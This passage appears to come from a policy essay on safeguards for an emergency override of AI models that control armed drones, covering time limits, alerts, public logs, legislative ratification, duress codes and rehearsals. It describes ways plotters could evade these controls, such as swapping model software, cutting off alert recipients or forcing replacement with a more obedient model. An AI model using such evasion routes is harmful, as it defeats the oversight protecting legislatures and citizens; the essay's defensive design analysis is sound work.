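The effects of an override can last after it expires, however short its time limit. Nobody can bring back people killed by a drone, or hold the vote that parliament would have taken the night its members were locked out. Even acts that a state can formally reverse may do lasting harm. President Roosevelt authorised the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942. Ackerman notes that President Ford symbolically rescinded the order in 1976 and Congress granted compensation in 1988, by which time many of the victims had died.

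The worst case is an override used to change the models. If a plotter replaces the models' software in the first hour, control returns to corrupted models when the override expires. This is another reason to forbid any change to the models during an override, and to keep the update key away from anyone who holds the override power.

### Returning control to the models

An individual order needs a time limit of minutes or hours, which the drones themselves should enforce. For example, an order approved with the holders' help might expire after 30 minutes. The drones would then switch to a safe default, such as returning to base, unless the models approved the order again. If the silent model still does not respond, the holders can supply its vote again.

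If a silent model has a 50% chance of responding again in each half-hour, only about 6% of these orders would still depend on the holders after two hours. The bigger benefit is that the other models can consider what has happened since their first decision. Models that approved a rescue at noon might learn at 12:30 that the drones have surrounded a courthouse. The holders' second vote adds less, because holders who were corrupt or deceived at noon probably still will be at 12:30.

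Ackerman's rising majorities work less well for a panel of five than for a legislature of 400, which has far more people to draw on. Requiring three of the five holders to agree, then four, then all five would make abuse harder at each step. But at the rates used earlier, a genuine rescue would lose its authority at the last step 41% of the time.

### An alarm and a record

Lawmakers in Seoul knew to hurry to the Assembly because President Yoon announced martial law in a broadcast. Someone who commands drones has less need to announce anything, so any request for an override should automatically trigger an immediate alert to every legislator, the courts, regional governments, the police and the press.

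Suppose 20 institutions receive notice of an override, and each has an independent 20% chance of recognising an abuse within ten minutes. The chance that at least one recognises it is 98.8%. If the person abusing the override cuts off all but five institutions, the chance falls to 67%. Recipients could guard against this by receiving a constant signal that no override is in use and treating its loss as an alarm. Ordinary network faults would then cause false alarms, and if there were too many, people would learn to ignore them.

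The watchers can delay or cancel the order. Legislators also need a place to meet other than the building the drones are most likely to surround.

The public logs used in website security are a good model for the record of overrides. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity, and created hundreds of false ones. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates. Each version of a log has a short fingerprint computed from all its entries, so anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint can detect a later alteration. Chrome now rejects publicly issued certificates that lack proof of submission to such logs.

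Drones could likewise reject an override order unless it carried signed receipts from three of five independent record-keepers, each of whom would immediately publish that the override had been used. The odds are the same as for three of five holders, so a plotter would have a 0.9% chance of corrupting enough record-keepers to keep the override secret, and the requirement would block 0.9% of genuine overrides. The record would preserve the official's claim but couldn't show whether it was true.

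Publishing everything immediately could help the gunmen the drones are looking for. The record-keepers could announce right away that an override is in use and roughly where, and release the rest later. Ackerman would leave such choices to a legislative committee with an opposition majority and immediate access to all the government's documents. The opposition would have little reason to hide the government's mistakes, and fear of blame for helping terrorists would discourage it from revealing too much.

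### Ratification, reversal and liability

The legislature should have to vote on every use of the override, perhaps within 48 hours. If it voted no or didn't vote by the deadline, the order's effects would end. Gross's version of ratification, by contrast, leaves the timing and the result open.

Under the ARTICLE ONE Act, when an emergency ends, officials would stop using the emergency powers, return unspent money and terminate contracts made under those powers. Court cases already under way would continue. For automated forces, a refusal to ratify should also mean withdrawing the drones, releasing anyone held without ordinary legal grounds and returning seized property. Ackerman adds full financial compensation for innocent people the government has detained.

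Compulsory ratification could also make an abuse look legitimate, since a legislature full of loyalists would approve it. South Africa's constitution limits this danger. Emergency measures can't apply to the past, so a government can't act first and declare an emergency later to make the act lawful. An emergency law also can't protect officials from liability for unlawful acts. Gross would let the legislature grant that protection, which fits his scheme because officials there have to break the law even in a real emergency, whereas officials using a lawful override don't. The ratification vote should therefore settle only whether an order's effects continue, and courts should decide whether anyone committed a crime.

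If key holders could go to prison for a wrong approval but faced no penalty for a wrong refusal, they would tend to refuse, and people would die in real emergencies. It seems better to reserve prison for lies and deliberate abuse, such as faking evidence or lending someone else a key, and to remove from the role those who make serious but honest mistakes. Some careless holders would get off lightly under this rule.

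Ackerman also wants a legislative inquiry after every emergency, again with an opposition majority and chair, and a public report within a year. A report that takes a year comes far too late to stop an abuse, but investigators have time to find out why the override was needed.

### When overrides become common

The state should publish how often officials request the override, how often the holders agree and which model did not respond. At the error rates used for the redesigned override, about 4.5 of every 1,000 lawful orders would go ahead only because of it. The law could require an independent review whenever the number of these cases reached ten per 1,000 lawful orders. If the true rate stayed at 4.5 and the uses were independent of one another, the number would reach ten by chance less than 2% of the time. If the true rate tripled, it would do so about 86% of the time. A state that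 gives only 100 lawful orders a year would take ten years to reach 1,000, so it should also investigate each use of the override.

The review should lead to a repair, such as adding a spare model or a separate power supply. At Bayer, routine bypassing hid a weak heater for years, and publishing the number of overrides would make a similar defect harder to miss. But a duty to repair could also help a plotter, who might repeatedly stop a model from responding to get it replaced with a more obedient one. The repair should therefore fix whatever stopped the model from responding, and replacing a model should still require the usual public notice and independent tests.

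### If the reviewers are gone

All of this review depends on a functioning legislature and functioning courts. The legislature will not hold a vote if someone has used the override to arrest its members.

A state can prepare for missing reviewers by treating a missed review as a refusal. The drones would need new authorisation from the legislature after, say, six hours, and would return to base without it. Locking legislators out would then shorten the override. An enemy could exploit the same rule by attacking parliament to ground the drones, so it shouldn't apply to defence against invasion, for which the state has delegated authority in advance.

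A substitute body could also give the authorisation. Germany's constitution provides for a joint committee of members from both chambers, which can act if parliament can't meet. Spreading such a body's members across several cities would make them harder to capture together.

Plotters could still make legislators authorise the drones at gunpoint. Poland's Sejm ratified the loss of territory in 1773 with Russian troops in the capital. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to switch them off but secretly calls for help. Legislators could have a similar code that appears to authorise the drones but actually recalls them. Plotters who knew about it would threaten to punish anyone who used it, but they couldn't tell in advance which code a member had entered.

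None of these safeguards works if the plotter can rewrite the drones' software and remove the time limit. They also don't help much if one party has captured the legislature, the courts and the substitute body before the override is used. The reviewers would then be people who approve of the abuse, and resistance would depend on citizens and on whatever human police and soldiers the state had kept.

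### Rehearsals

An override that nobody practises may fail when the state needs it. At Kuraray, the training didn't explain when to use the emergency valve, and nobody asked to open it. A rehearsal can reveal that a holder's key has expired, that the alarm goes to someone who has retired, or that the drones don't return control to the models on time.

It takes many rehearsals to show that a procedure is reliable. After 12 successful monthly drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 3% would take about 100 successful drills. By then the holders would have approved far more practice orders than real ones, and approval might have become a habit.

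Drills should therefore test refusal as well. If half of them included an order that the holders ought to reject, such as one to surround a court during a flood rescue, holders who always agreed would fail. The state could also test most of the parts separately, since engineers can check keys, alarms and timers every week without asking anyone to approve an order.

Rehearsals of the override should use test keys that real drones reject, so that someone who mistakes a drill for a real emergency can't launch anything. In January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii made that mistake during an unannounced drill and sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming missile. The recorded message that started the drill had included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

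An exercise can also hide preparations for a real attack. Russian troops were in Belarus for announced exercises in February 2022, and some of them invaded Ukraine from there days after the exercises were due to end. A president could move armed drones near parliament and call it an exercise. Full rehearsals should use unarmed drones far from the capital, on dates chosen by somebody other than the president. The concurrence rule should apply to any real movement of armed drones.
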